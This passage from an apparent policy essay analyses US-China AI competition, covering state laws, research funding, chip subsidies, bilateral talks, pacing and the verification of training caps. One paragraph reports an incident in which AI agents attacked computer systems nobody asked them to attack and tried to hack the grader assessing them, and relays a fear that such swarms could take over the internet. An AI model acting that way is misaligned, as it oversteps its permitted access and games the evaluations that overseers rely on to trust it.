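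The best reply, from the dominance doctrine, is that past leads that lasted only months are a poor guide to the next one if automated AI research lets a lead grow. The gap between American and Chinese models widened in autumn 2026, which gives this reply some support, although distillation defences and chip shortages may also explain the change.

Even if a lead could become permanent, most safety rules would not make a developer lose it. In early December, Moonshot's best model was 93 days behind the American frontier. A rule that delayed each American release by 90 days would remove most of that market advantage. But a laboratory could keep using an unreleased model for research, so its technical lead would shrink much less. Publishing a safety plan or hiring an auditor would take almost no research time. A limit on training or internal use would slow research directly, which is why Amodei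 ties his call for pacing to stricter controls on China.

Abiri's evidence on the cost of rules is weaker than his conclusion. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, where companies had years to adapt. Even so, his evidence puts the burden on companies to explain which AI rules would delay them and by how long.

### State laws and the White House Accord

Competition with China has become an argument against state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China, but the ban did not become law. OpenAI had told the White House that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override those affecting frontier models. By July 2026, super PACs were spending money to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them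 (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

There is a good case for a single national law. Fifty sets of rules could contradict one another, and a large state can in effect regulate developers across the country. State officials also lack the classified information they would need to judge threats from China.

But a strict national law would solve those problems just as well as a lenient one. Leading the Future wants a national law and light regulation, but the complaint about conflicting rules supports only the national law. State laws can also apply to Chinese companies that serve customers in the state. New York's RAISE Act mainly requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. That alone seems unlikely to let China overtake the United States, though the combined burden of many such laws could be larger.

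The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is a second test. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These companies accepted safety commitments that no Chinese competitor had to match. If every safety obligation gave China an advantage, they would have had good reason to refuse. Their acceptance suggests that they consider some oversight tolerable, at least when their main American rivals accept it too.

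But the accord is voluntary, so it is weak evidence of whether the companies would accept rules with penalties. It also resembles the voluntary partnership with the federal government that OpenAI requested in 2025 in place of burdensome state rules. The January standards will show how much the companies have given up. They would be giving something up if the standards let an auditor publish unwelcome findings, rather than only requiring them to have one.

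### When a firm's interest serves the country

A company's interest comes closest to the national interest when the same event would hurt both the company and the country. If Chinese spies stole the weights of an OpenAI model, OpenAI would lose its investment and the United States would lose part of its lead. The government can reasonably rely on OpenAI's desire to prevent that, though it may still need to require more security than the company would pay for on its own.

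Nvidia gets paid even for chips that are later smuggled, so its reasons to investigate customers come from the law, its reputation and the risk of losing licences. Huang told senators that identifying the final users was a real problem because they were not Nvidia's customers. Nvidia has developed software that can locate its chips, but he said that not every customer or country would accept it. A seller that insisted on it could lose business to one that did not, so requiring it of every seller by law would serve the United States better than leaving it voluntary.

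Export controls can also serve both a company and its country for a time, then put their interests in conflict. Anthropic and the United States both gain if controls keep a dangerous capability out of hostile hands. If the controls only kept cheaper models off the market, Anthropic would gain and American customers would pay more. The usual positions reversed in June 2026, when a government letter citing security forced Anthropic to switch off two models. Anthropic had argued for strict controls on others but thought this one went too far.

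Officials can bring these interests closer by making companies lose money when their choices cause harm. BIS could refuse new H200 licences to a seller whose chips keep turning up in China, or Congress could make developers liable for serious accidents. These measures would give Nvidia a financial reason to check where its chips go, and developers a financial reason to test their models carefully, even if their views of China stayed the same.

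## Innovation policy for the public good under national rivalry

Penalties can make AI companies more careful, but they don't make companies pay for research that mostly benefits other people. Governments have long paid for much of that research. Rivalry with another country affects how much they spend, who receives the money and whether anyone publishes the results.

### Why governments pay for research

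The standard explanation for why companies spend too little on basic research dates from the Cold War. The American economist Richard Nelson opened *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) with an allusion to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched two years earlier. He argued that nobody can predict what such research will be good for. A chip company might pay for mathematics that turns out to help drug makers. Only a large company with many lines of business can expect to use much of what it discovers.

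In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling knowledge. Buyers can't judge what an idea is worth until they have heard it, and then they no longer need to pay. Another person can use an existing idea at almost no cost, so society gains most if it is free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it.

A published theorem is a public good, but a data centre is not, because two researchers can't use the same chip at full power at the same time. An open-weight model falls in between, because anyone can copy it, but running it takes hardware that most people don't have.

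Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Companies are more likely to underfund particular ingredients of AI, such as shared scientific data, than AI as a whole. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, gives the example of the Protein Data Bank, a free collection of protein structures that began at a US government laboratory. Google DeepMind later used it to train AlphaFold, which predicts such structures. Google gained a great deal from this public data, and so did biologists, because DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for free.

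### What rivalry changes

Suppose a research project costs 80. It would earn a company 60 and benefit the whole country by 100, including the company's 60. If the researchers publish, a rival country gains 50.

No company will do the project, because it would lose 20. A government that ignores the rival sees a net gain of 20, so it pays for the project and publishes the results. A government that cares about its rival's gains subtracts them, multiplied by the rivalry weight ψ. Publishing is then worth

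20 − 50ψ

which is positive only if ψ is below 0.4.

The government could also fund the project and keep the results secret. Suppose secrecy denies the rival everything but also keeps the results from many researchers at home, so the national benefit falls from 100 to 85. The secret project is then worth 5, whatever the value of ψ.

| Rivalry weight ψ | Value of publishing | Value of secrecy | Better choice |
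| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 5 | Publish |
| 0.2 | 10 | 5 | Publish |
| 0.35 | 2.5 | 5 | Keep secret |
| 0.5 | −5 | 5 | Keep secret |

When secrecy is an option, the government stops publishing at ψ = 0.3, even though publishing would still be better than doing nothing. The two countries together would gain 70 from publishing and only 5 from secrecy.

If each country has such a project and both publish, each gains 20 from its own and 50 from the other's. Each country's score is then 70 − 70ψ, compared with 5 − 5ψ if both keep their results secret. Both score higher when both publish, as long as ψ is below 1, but if ψ is above 0.3, each can score higher still by withholding its own results while reading the other's.

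Rivalry can also be a reason to publish. If foreign developers build on a country's work, its companies may win customers and its standards may spread. If these benefits are worth an extra 15, publishing is better than secrecy as long as ψ is below 0.6. This helps explain why Chinese companies give away models during a technology conflict, and why the US government has started to sponsor open models of its own.

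### Federal science budgets

Most federal grants for basic research at universities lead to published papers, so the benefits spread widely. The beneficiaries include large technology companies, which read the papers and hire the students, and Chinese laboratories.

In April 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university computer science, by more than half. Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that the administration expected the agency to make far fewer awards. Scientific American noted that Congress had rejected similar cuts the year before and kept science spending roughly flat.

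The table shows some proposals for the 2027 fiscal year. The figures come from FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026), the DOE Office of Science's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, Hill Heat's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

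| Agency | 2026 budget | Proposal for 2027 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $4 billion (White House) | −54% |
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $7 billion (House subcommittee) | −20% |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | $8.24 billion | $7.14 billion (White House) | −13% |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | $29.2 billion | $32.8 billion (White House) | +12% |
| BIS | About $235 million | $414 million (Senate committee) | +76% |

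*Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators want a modest increase for NSF, so the final figure will probably be well above the White House's request. Current funding runs out on 11 December.

The White House wants to spend less on research and more on the military. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) reports a proposed 10 percent cut to non-defence spending and a 42 percent increase for defence. The Energy Department says AI, quantum computing and fusion remain priorities within its smaller science budget. That protects fields officials already consider promising, but Nelson's argument for public funding applies most strongly to research whose uses nobody can foresee.

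Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reports early signs that spending cuts are slowing AI research. Its example is a computer science department in North Carolina that began limiting recruitment to three graduate researchers in 2024. This is weak evidence because it concerns one department and the limit began before Trump returned to office.

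### The National AI Research Resource

University researchers who want to study large models often can't afford the computing power. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF started as a pilot in January 2024, gives them access to chips, data and models from federal agencies and companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

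NSF is now making the programme permanent. It awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre, and announced a separate $100 million programme for NSF's state and regional AI hubs. In 2023, a federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years.

The operations award pays for coordination, training and a website rather than for chips. Even if the whole $7 million a year went to renting advanced chips at $3.50 an hour each, it would cover only about 230 of them, enough to study and adapt models but far too few to train a frontier one.

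The programme therefore depends on donors. NSF reports that more than 25 private partners contribute, including leading technology companies. Researchers benefit directly, and the public benefits when they publish. The donors gain too, because students who learn on one company's cloud service may keep using it. Researchers might hesitate to investigate a donor's models, although there is no public evidence that this has happened.

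### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. The Energy Department runs it, and much of the work is connecting the department's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data.

The Genesis Mission has a headline budget of $5 billion across several agencies, according to *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026). The awards that IFP traced come to much less. The Department of Energy gave out $320 million for shared infrastructure, mostly to national laboratories, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). It then offered $294 million for research teams. Most of this money came from the department's existing budgets.

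In July the Department of Energy chose nearly 300 projects from applications that covered all 50 states, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). In October it announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) shows that universities lead at least six and national laboratories at least two. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a start-up, leads another. On this evidence, the research money is not mainly going to the dominant AI companies.

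By IFP's count, at least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, have signed agreements with the department. Members of the mission's consortium contribute computing power or expertise and get access to government data, experts and facilities in return. The public benefits if government scientists learn from the companies and publish what they find, but loses if a company gets exclusive use of data from publicly funded instruments to train a commercial model. IFP warns against simply handing money, data or expertise to industry.

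Genesis may also take money from other science. The White House requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support the mission, and a $1.1 billion cut to the Office of Science. The similar amounts don't prove that one would pay for the other. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). He has also said that Congress must appropriate more for research if the mission is to last (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

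IFP's other criticism is that the Genesis Mission has too many goals. The order creating it invoked the Manhattan Project, which had one goal, but the mission has 26 official challenges, from fusion to digitising old nuclear records. Fewer goals would make failure easier to see, but they would also leave some states without a project, which is a good political reason to keep the list long.

### Government-sponsored open models

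Genesis's clearest attempt at a public good is its open-models initiative, which began in summer 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) describes the planned models as "a shared public asset for scientific innovation". The first, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with Arcee, a small American developer. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) says the company has secured the computing power and will train the model, with contributions from the department's scientists.

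Open weights let a laboratory run the same version of a model indefinitely. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that scientists may need to keep one version for years. If a company changes or withdraws a hosted model halfway through a study, other researchers can't repeat the work.

The training data may be less open than the model itself. Outside groups can offer scientific text, datasets and tests for training, and each group states how the developers may handle its material, according to the Department of Energy (2026). This encourages groups with sensitive data to take part, but it could prevent other scientists from checking what the model was trained on.

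Arcee and Reflection AI are challengers to the dominant firms, and Reflection AI will supply open-weight models to the national laboratories. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." Reflection AI sells the alternative, and its claim is exaggerated, since many scientists already use closed models. Still, having the government as a customer helps such companies compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and everyone else can use the weights they publish.

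### Chip subsidies and equity stakes

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. It also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of the cost, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. A company spending $20 billion on a qualifying factory can save up to $7 billion in tax.

A chip factory gives the public something like insurance, though it is not itself a public good, because its owners sell every chip it makes. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, factories in Arizona would keep some supplies coming, and companies that had not paid for those factories would benefit too. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since around the end of 2024, so the subsidies have coincided with at least one important success.

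It is hard to tell how much of that success the subsidies were responsible for. In the worked example, a payment of just over 20 would persuade the company to do the project, which is much cheaper than the government paying 80. But officials don't know the company's true return. If it is 90 rather than 60, the company would have gone ahead anyway, and the payment only enriches its shareholders. TSMC won grants of up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona factories, then announced $100 billion of further investment in 2025 with no new grants. It may have been responding to Trump's threats of tariffs on imported chips.

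In August 2025 the Trump administration turned most of Intel's remaining subsidies into shares. The government used $8.9 billion it had already promised the company to buy just under 10 percent of Intel at $20.47 a share. It also dropped earlier conditions that would have let it reclaim grants or take part of the profits. By the end of the year the shares traded at about $37, so the stake was worth roughly $16 billion.

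Supporters of the deal point out that taxpayers got an asset for money that Intel would otherwise have received as a grant. But share prices measure what a company earns for its owners, while the argument for subsidies depends on benefits the company can't capture. A subsidised project could lose money for investors and still be good for the country, as in the worked example. A large profit suggests that private investors might eventually have paid for the project themselves, unless they had misjudged it.

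Ownership also gives officials a reason to favour Intel. The government agreed to be a passive owner and took no seat on the company's board, but it still buys chips, sets tariffs and grants export licences. Each of these decisions can now raise or lower the value of its shares in Intel, and it holds no shares in Intel's American competitors.

That same month, the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, a nonprofit the Biden administration had chosen to run shared chip research. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said Biden officials had set up Natcast unlawfully. Whether or not he is right, Nelson's and Arrow's argument for public funding applies much better to shared research than to a stake in Intel.

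### China's state funds and AI Plus

China relies more on state investment funds. The third round of its main chip fund, which opened in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in capital from the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors. That is somewhat more than the American factory grants, though the fund buys stakes in companies and will spend the money over many years. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, partly from the chip fund.

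The money goes mainly to companies that make chips, chipmaking equipment and materials. Local governments also help these companies' customers. Some give start-ups vouchers for computing power, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that several provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Data centres that used Nvidia chips did not qualify, so part of the benefit went to domestic chipmakers such as Huawei.

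State funds can waste money as well as capture too little of the benefit. China's chip fund has a mixed record. Chinese investigators detained several executives connected with the fund in 2022, after Tsinghua Unigroup, a company it had backed, went through bankruptcy. But the fund also supported SMIC, which now makes Huawei's AI chips.

The AI Plus policy of August 2025 is closer to what economists recommend, because it promotes the use of AI across the economy. It sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and software agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also calls for "a thriving open-source ecosystem", as Jin and colleagues note. The adoption targets measure how many people use AI rather than how much they benefit, and local officials who must meet them may push AI into places where it is of little use.

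Open models have produced benefits that their original developers did not capture. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that outside developers had trained further. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, and the advantage was largest for small models. Choosing the best of many versions after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain somewhat, but the outside developers still improved the models without the original company having to pay them.

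### China's claim to offer a public good

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as an international public good. At the World AI Conference in 2026, Xi called on the world to "encourage open-source development". Open models can be a public good even though China has self-interested reasons for promoting them.

The models that Chinese companies have already published fit the description of a public good. A hospital in Kenya that downloads Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, and doing so doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Future models may fit the description less well, because officials have already discussed limits on the most advanced releases, and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max for its own reasons.

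China also restricts knowledge in a field where it leads. Since December 2023 it has banned exports of the technology for extracting and separating rare earths. Chinese refiners could share these methods and still use them, just as a developer could share an AI model. Beijing keeps them secret because other countries' ignorance gives it leverage. At home, China blocks ChatGPT and requires AI services offered to the public to follow its censorship rules.

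The US government behaves similarly. It publishes Genesis models but restricts chips, and in 2026 it cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. As the worked example would predict, each government shares most where sharing wins users and least where secrecy gives it power over the other.

### Does rivalry raise research spending?

The US response to Sputnik is the best evidence that national rivalry can produce innovation for the public good. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million in the 1958 financial year to $134 million in 1959. Congress created NASA and paid for science teaching and student loans. The Pentagon set up the agency now called DARPA, which later funded the network that became the internet. Few of these programmes would have grown so quickly without fear of the Soviet Union, and people all over the world have benefited from the results.

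Competition with China helped the CHIPS and Science Act pass a divided Congress in 2022. The act authorised $17.8 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2026, about twice what it received in 2022. But an authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. For 2026 it gave NSF $8.75 billion, less than half the authorised amount. The act itself provided the $39 billion for chip factories, so companies could rely on it.

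Rivalry raised spending on factories much more reliably than spending on open research. One reason may be that a factory's owner, workers and senator know what they would lose without the spending, while the people who would benefit from basic research don't yet know they will need it.

The federal government paid for about two-thirds of American research and development in the mid-1960s and pays for about a fifth today. Politicians who wanted to beat the Soviet Union had to expand public programmes, but those who want to beat China in AI can help companies like Nvidia or OpenAI instead. These companies employ many lobbyists to propose ways of doing so.

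Rivalry may also make science less open by driving researchers away. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with a drop of 80 percent in 2025 alone. Suspicion of Chinese scientists probably contributed, but wider immigration policy and better jobs elsewhere may have too. Commercial secrecy has also made research less open, and companies would keep their best methods from American competitors even if China had no AI industry.

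The US response to Sputnik was less generous than the comparison may suggest. Much of the new money went to missiles and the Moon landings, whose contractors were large companies. Research funded because of a rivalry can also lose that funding when the rival falls behind. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 percent in 1966 to less than 1.5 percent by the mid-1970s, after the United States had won the race to the Moon.

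### Countries that depend on others' AI

Neither government in the worked example counts what the rest of the world gains. If other countries would gain 200 from the published results, they lose more from secrecy than the two rivals lose together.

Other countries can also lose access to AI models they already use. When a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, companies abroad that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. Woodward and Rogoyski report that allies received no exemption at first and that France's president warned European governments could not build on models someone might switch off overnight.

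They argue that such a cutoff could also weaken a country's defences if attackers had strong models and its own security teams did not. This is more a future danger than a present one because, as they acknowledge, most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as outdated software, which any country can fix without a frontier model.

The risk of a cutoff can make a weaker model the better choice. Suppose a hospital system saves $10 million a year with a foreign company's hosted model but would have to spend $30 million if access suddenly stopped. An open-weight model on its own servers would save it $8 million a year. The hosted model is worth more only if the chance of a cutoff in any year is below about 7 percent.

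Most countries cannot build their own frontier model. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the relevant computing power, and the cost of training the best models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, if training one of the best models cost $1 billion today, training one in three years would cost $8 billion to $43 billion.

The competition over frontier AI has been compared to satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, and Russia and China invested in theirs. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Duplicating frontier AI would be harder, because a satellite system stays useful for many years while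 a frontier model is out of date within months.

Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running open-weight models on domestic hardware and sharing computing power within regions. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it. A guarantee offers little protection if a later president can ignore it, and domestic hardware still needs chips. Malaysia and Brazil, for example, now need American licences for advanced chips.

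Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States, its allies and private companies develop frontier AI together. They would start with a pilot project, increase investment as it succeeded and eventually absorb competing projects. Allies would share the technology and its benefits, which Belfield thinks would make the project more legitimate and less threatening than one run by a single country or by large technology companies.

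Part of Belfield's case for partnership was that frontier training would soon cost more than almost any company could afford. American companies have since raised far more money than most governments could offer, so they need partners less than Belfield expected. The allies need the partnership more than the companies do, and in return they can offer mainly electricity, researchers, customers and, in the Netherlands' case, ASML's machines.

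## What the two governments have agreed about AI

The United States and China have agreed on far less than the partnership Belfield proposes between the United States and its allies. The two governments have said that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, started a dialogue on AI and promised to set up a channel for AI incidents. None of these steps limits the AI that either country may build.

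### The 2024 talks

The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Part of the problem was that the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had seen climate talks, while Washington wanted to manage security risks.

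In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It was a political statement, and neither side can check whether the other keeps to it. It also required little of Washington, because the United States had adopted the same policy for its own forces in 2022. The statement does not cover AI that detects an attack or recommends a response, so a president could keep formal control but have to decide within minutes with only a computer's advice.

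The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks, with Bessent leading the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

### The incident channel

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi accepted the idea within the week.

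The two governments describe their agreement on AI in nearly the same words. China's official list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version. China said the next exchange would take place "in November 2026", while the White House said "by November 2026".

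The two governments differ more on terminology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI", but China's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters because officials on both sides need to know which events to report. The published sentences do not define an incident, name the offices at each end of the channel or set a deadline for reporting.

Such a channel could be used for incidents like the one this summer involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" that was assessing their performance. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

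If American agents did this to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing could easily mistake an accident for an attack by the US government. They could learn from a quick message where the agents came from and how to block them. ThePrint quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, as saying that both sides want to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

The channel will help only if officials use it, and reporting an accident means admitting a failure and perhaps revealing what a secret model can do. The other side also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

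| Measure | What the governments have done | How far it commits them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control over nuclear use | Biden and Xi affirmed it in 2024 | Political statement without checks |
| AI dialogue | Officials met in September 2026 and planned another exchange for November | Promise to keep talking |
| AI incident channel | Trump and Xi announced it in September 2026, without a start date | Promise to set it up |
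| Memorandum on military crisis communication | The two militaries agreed to conclude it "as soon as possible" | Promise to finish it |
| Limits on training or releasing models | China's list of September agreements includes none | None |

Minimum guardrails, a few basic limits that both governments would impose on their own developers, would be a larger step than the incident channel. If the leaders agreed on any in Shenzhen in November, the best evidence would be matching statements from both governments, like those on the channel. Ng, reporting from the summit, listed better communication on AI risks among the results of the earlier meetings.

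Trump's public position also makes shared rules look unlikely for now. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026), he vowed in his Shenzhen speech to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, but added that "we have to be careful". His vow would not rule out limits that each government set for itself.

### Should controls come before an agreement?

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* connects safety to export controls. He uses "pacing" to mean giving developers enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, while training continues. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

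Amodei's plan would first put evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can.

Amodei also wants Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he welcomed the incident channel and restated the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

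Simple arithmetic explains why he wants both. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and slows to half its normal speed, while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 12 months, in which American developers have made six months' worth of progress. They have gained six months for safety work, exactly the length of their lead. In general,

time gained = L × (1 − s) / (c − s)

where L is the lead, and s and c are the American and Chinese speeds as fractions of normal. If controls cut China's speed by a quarter, so that c = 0.75, the time gained doubles to 12 months. If they cut it to half, China never catches up.

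On most measures the American lead is three to seven months, so by itself it cannot provide the year or two Amodei wants. But Chinese developers learn from American models and research, so an American slowdown would probably slow them somewhat even without new controls. The formula does not account for this because it treats the two speeds as independent.

Lifland (2026), writing for the research group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, starts from the same short lead but reverses the order. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which probably requires a deal with China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research first, to buy time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if talks failed and China seemed determined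 to race, and would then go as slowly as possible while trying to slow China down.

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry treated an executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected more specifically that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to widen the American lead over China in the meantime. Bauschard similarly asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

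Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, takes a middle position. He argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Some critics, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, object to slowing down at all.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Can it be checked? |
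| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra time would make AI much safer | Amodei and Lifland | Partly, if evaluators can confirm that safety methods improve |
| Controls slow Chinese developers | Amodei | Yes, but slowly, from release dates and estimates of computing power |
| China would use an American slowdown to catch up | Amodei | Only by slowing down |
| Controls make Beijing less willing to accept limits | Critics of controls | Partly, from whether talks stop after new controls |
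| Controls push China to race | Critics of controls | Partly, from its plans, spending and chip purchases |
| Beijing would accept limits on fair terms | Anyone who hopes for a deal | Only by making an offer |

The evidence so far suggests that chip controls do not prevent modest agreements. The two countries agreed on the incident channel while strict controls were in force, and the Shenzhen summit went ahead three days after Washington tightened them. But the channel requires China to give up almost nothing. Resentment of the controls would matter much more in negotiating a limit on training, because such a limit could make China's lag behind the United States permanent.

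The claim that controls make China race is weaker, because Beijing kept out most of the approved H200s even after four years of controls.

Salib's approach has an advantage over simply keeping the controls in place, because controls give China a reason to agree only if agreeing would get them lifted. But lifting them would give China more computing power, so the United States would need a reliable way to see how China used it.

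### Checking a limit on training

Governments have to define a limit before they can verify compliance with it. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The simplest version is a cap on the number of computing operations in a single training run.

Take a cap of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. At 400 trillion operations a second, one H100 would need about 2.9 million days to reach it. The time falls as the developer adds chips:

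| H100s in use | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 8 years |
| 16,000 | 6 months |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

Inspectors could therefore ignore small data centres and concentrate on large ones, which are hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs at least 150 megawatts, including cooling, and satellites can detect its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a blogger's guide to the academic research, covers both unilateral and bilateral methods. A country can study satellite images and trade records on its own. It needs the other's cooperation to count chips inside a building or find out what they are doing.

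Chips help with verification because a government can count them. Anyone can copy a model or its training code in secret, but only a few factories can make advanced chips. Inspectors could start from factory records, give each chip a unique ID and ask each country to declare where its chips are. They would then visit a random sample. If 5 percent of the declared chips were missing, checking 100 at random would reveal at least one missing chip 99.4 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If only 1 percent were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

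Counting chips does not show whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and they would repeat short, randomly chosen parts of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. This takes far less computing power than repeating the whole run, though developers would want the checks done at a secure site to protect their secrets.

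Any such system has serious gaps. Estimates of the chips smuggled into China range from tens of thousands to a million, so inspectors would not know how many chips to look for. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, the same cap allows more capable ones, so governments would have to keep lowering it. The cap also would not stop AI systems from improving their successors through many small experiments. Amodei wants separate speed limits on that kind of research, which inspectors could enforce only by seeing what happens inside a laboratory. His embedded evaluators could do this in California, but China would have to let similar evaluators into its companies.

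Export controls both help and hinder verification. They have led American officials and companies to develop ways of tracking chips, which inspectors could use. But the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hide the chips they have, and encourage production in Chinese factories whose records outsiders cannot see.

### How trade deadlines affect the talks

The AI talks depend on the trade talks for both their negotiators and their timing. Bessent leads the American side of both, and the teams discussed AI during their trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This link has helped the AI talks so far because the truce's deadlines bring the leaders together often. Officials preparing for a summit want something to announce, and an incident channel is easier to agree on than a tariff.

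A limit on training would probably take years to negotiate, so the schedule suits small promises better. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the governments to discuss pacing in September, but China's list of results does not mention it.

Stanciuc reports that Bessent's proposal also left chip controls out of the talks. An incident channel can work without discussing them, but officials could not verify a limit on training without discussing who has which chips. Chips would then be part of both the trade dispute and the safety talks, and a concession in one could look like it was made in exchange for something in the other.

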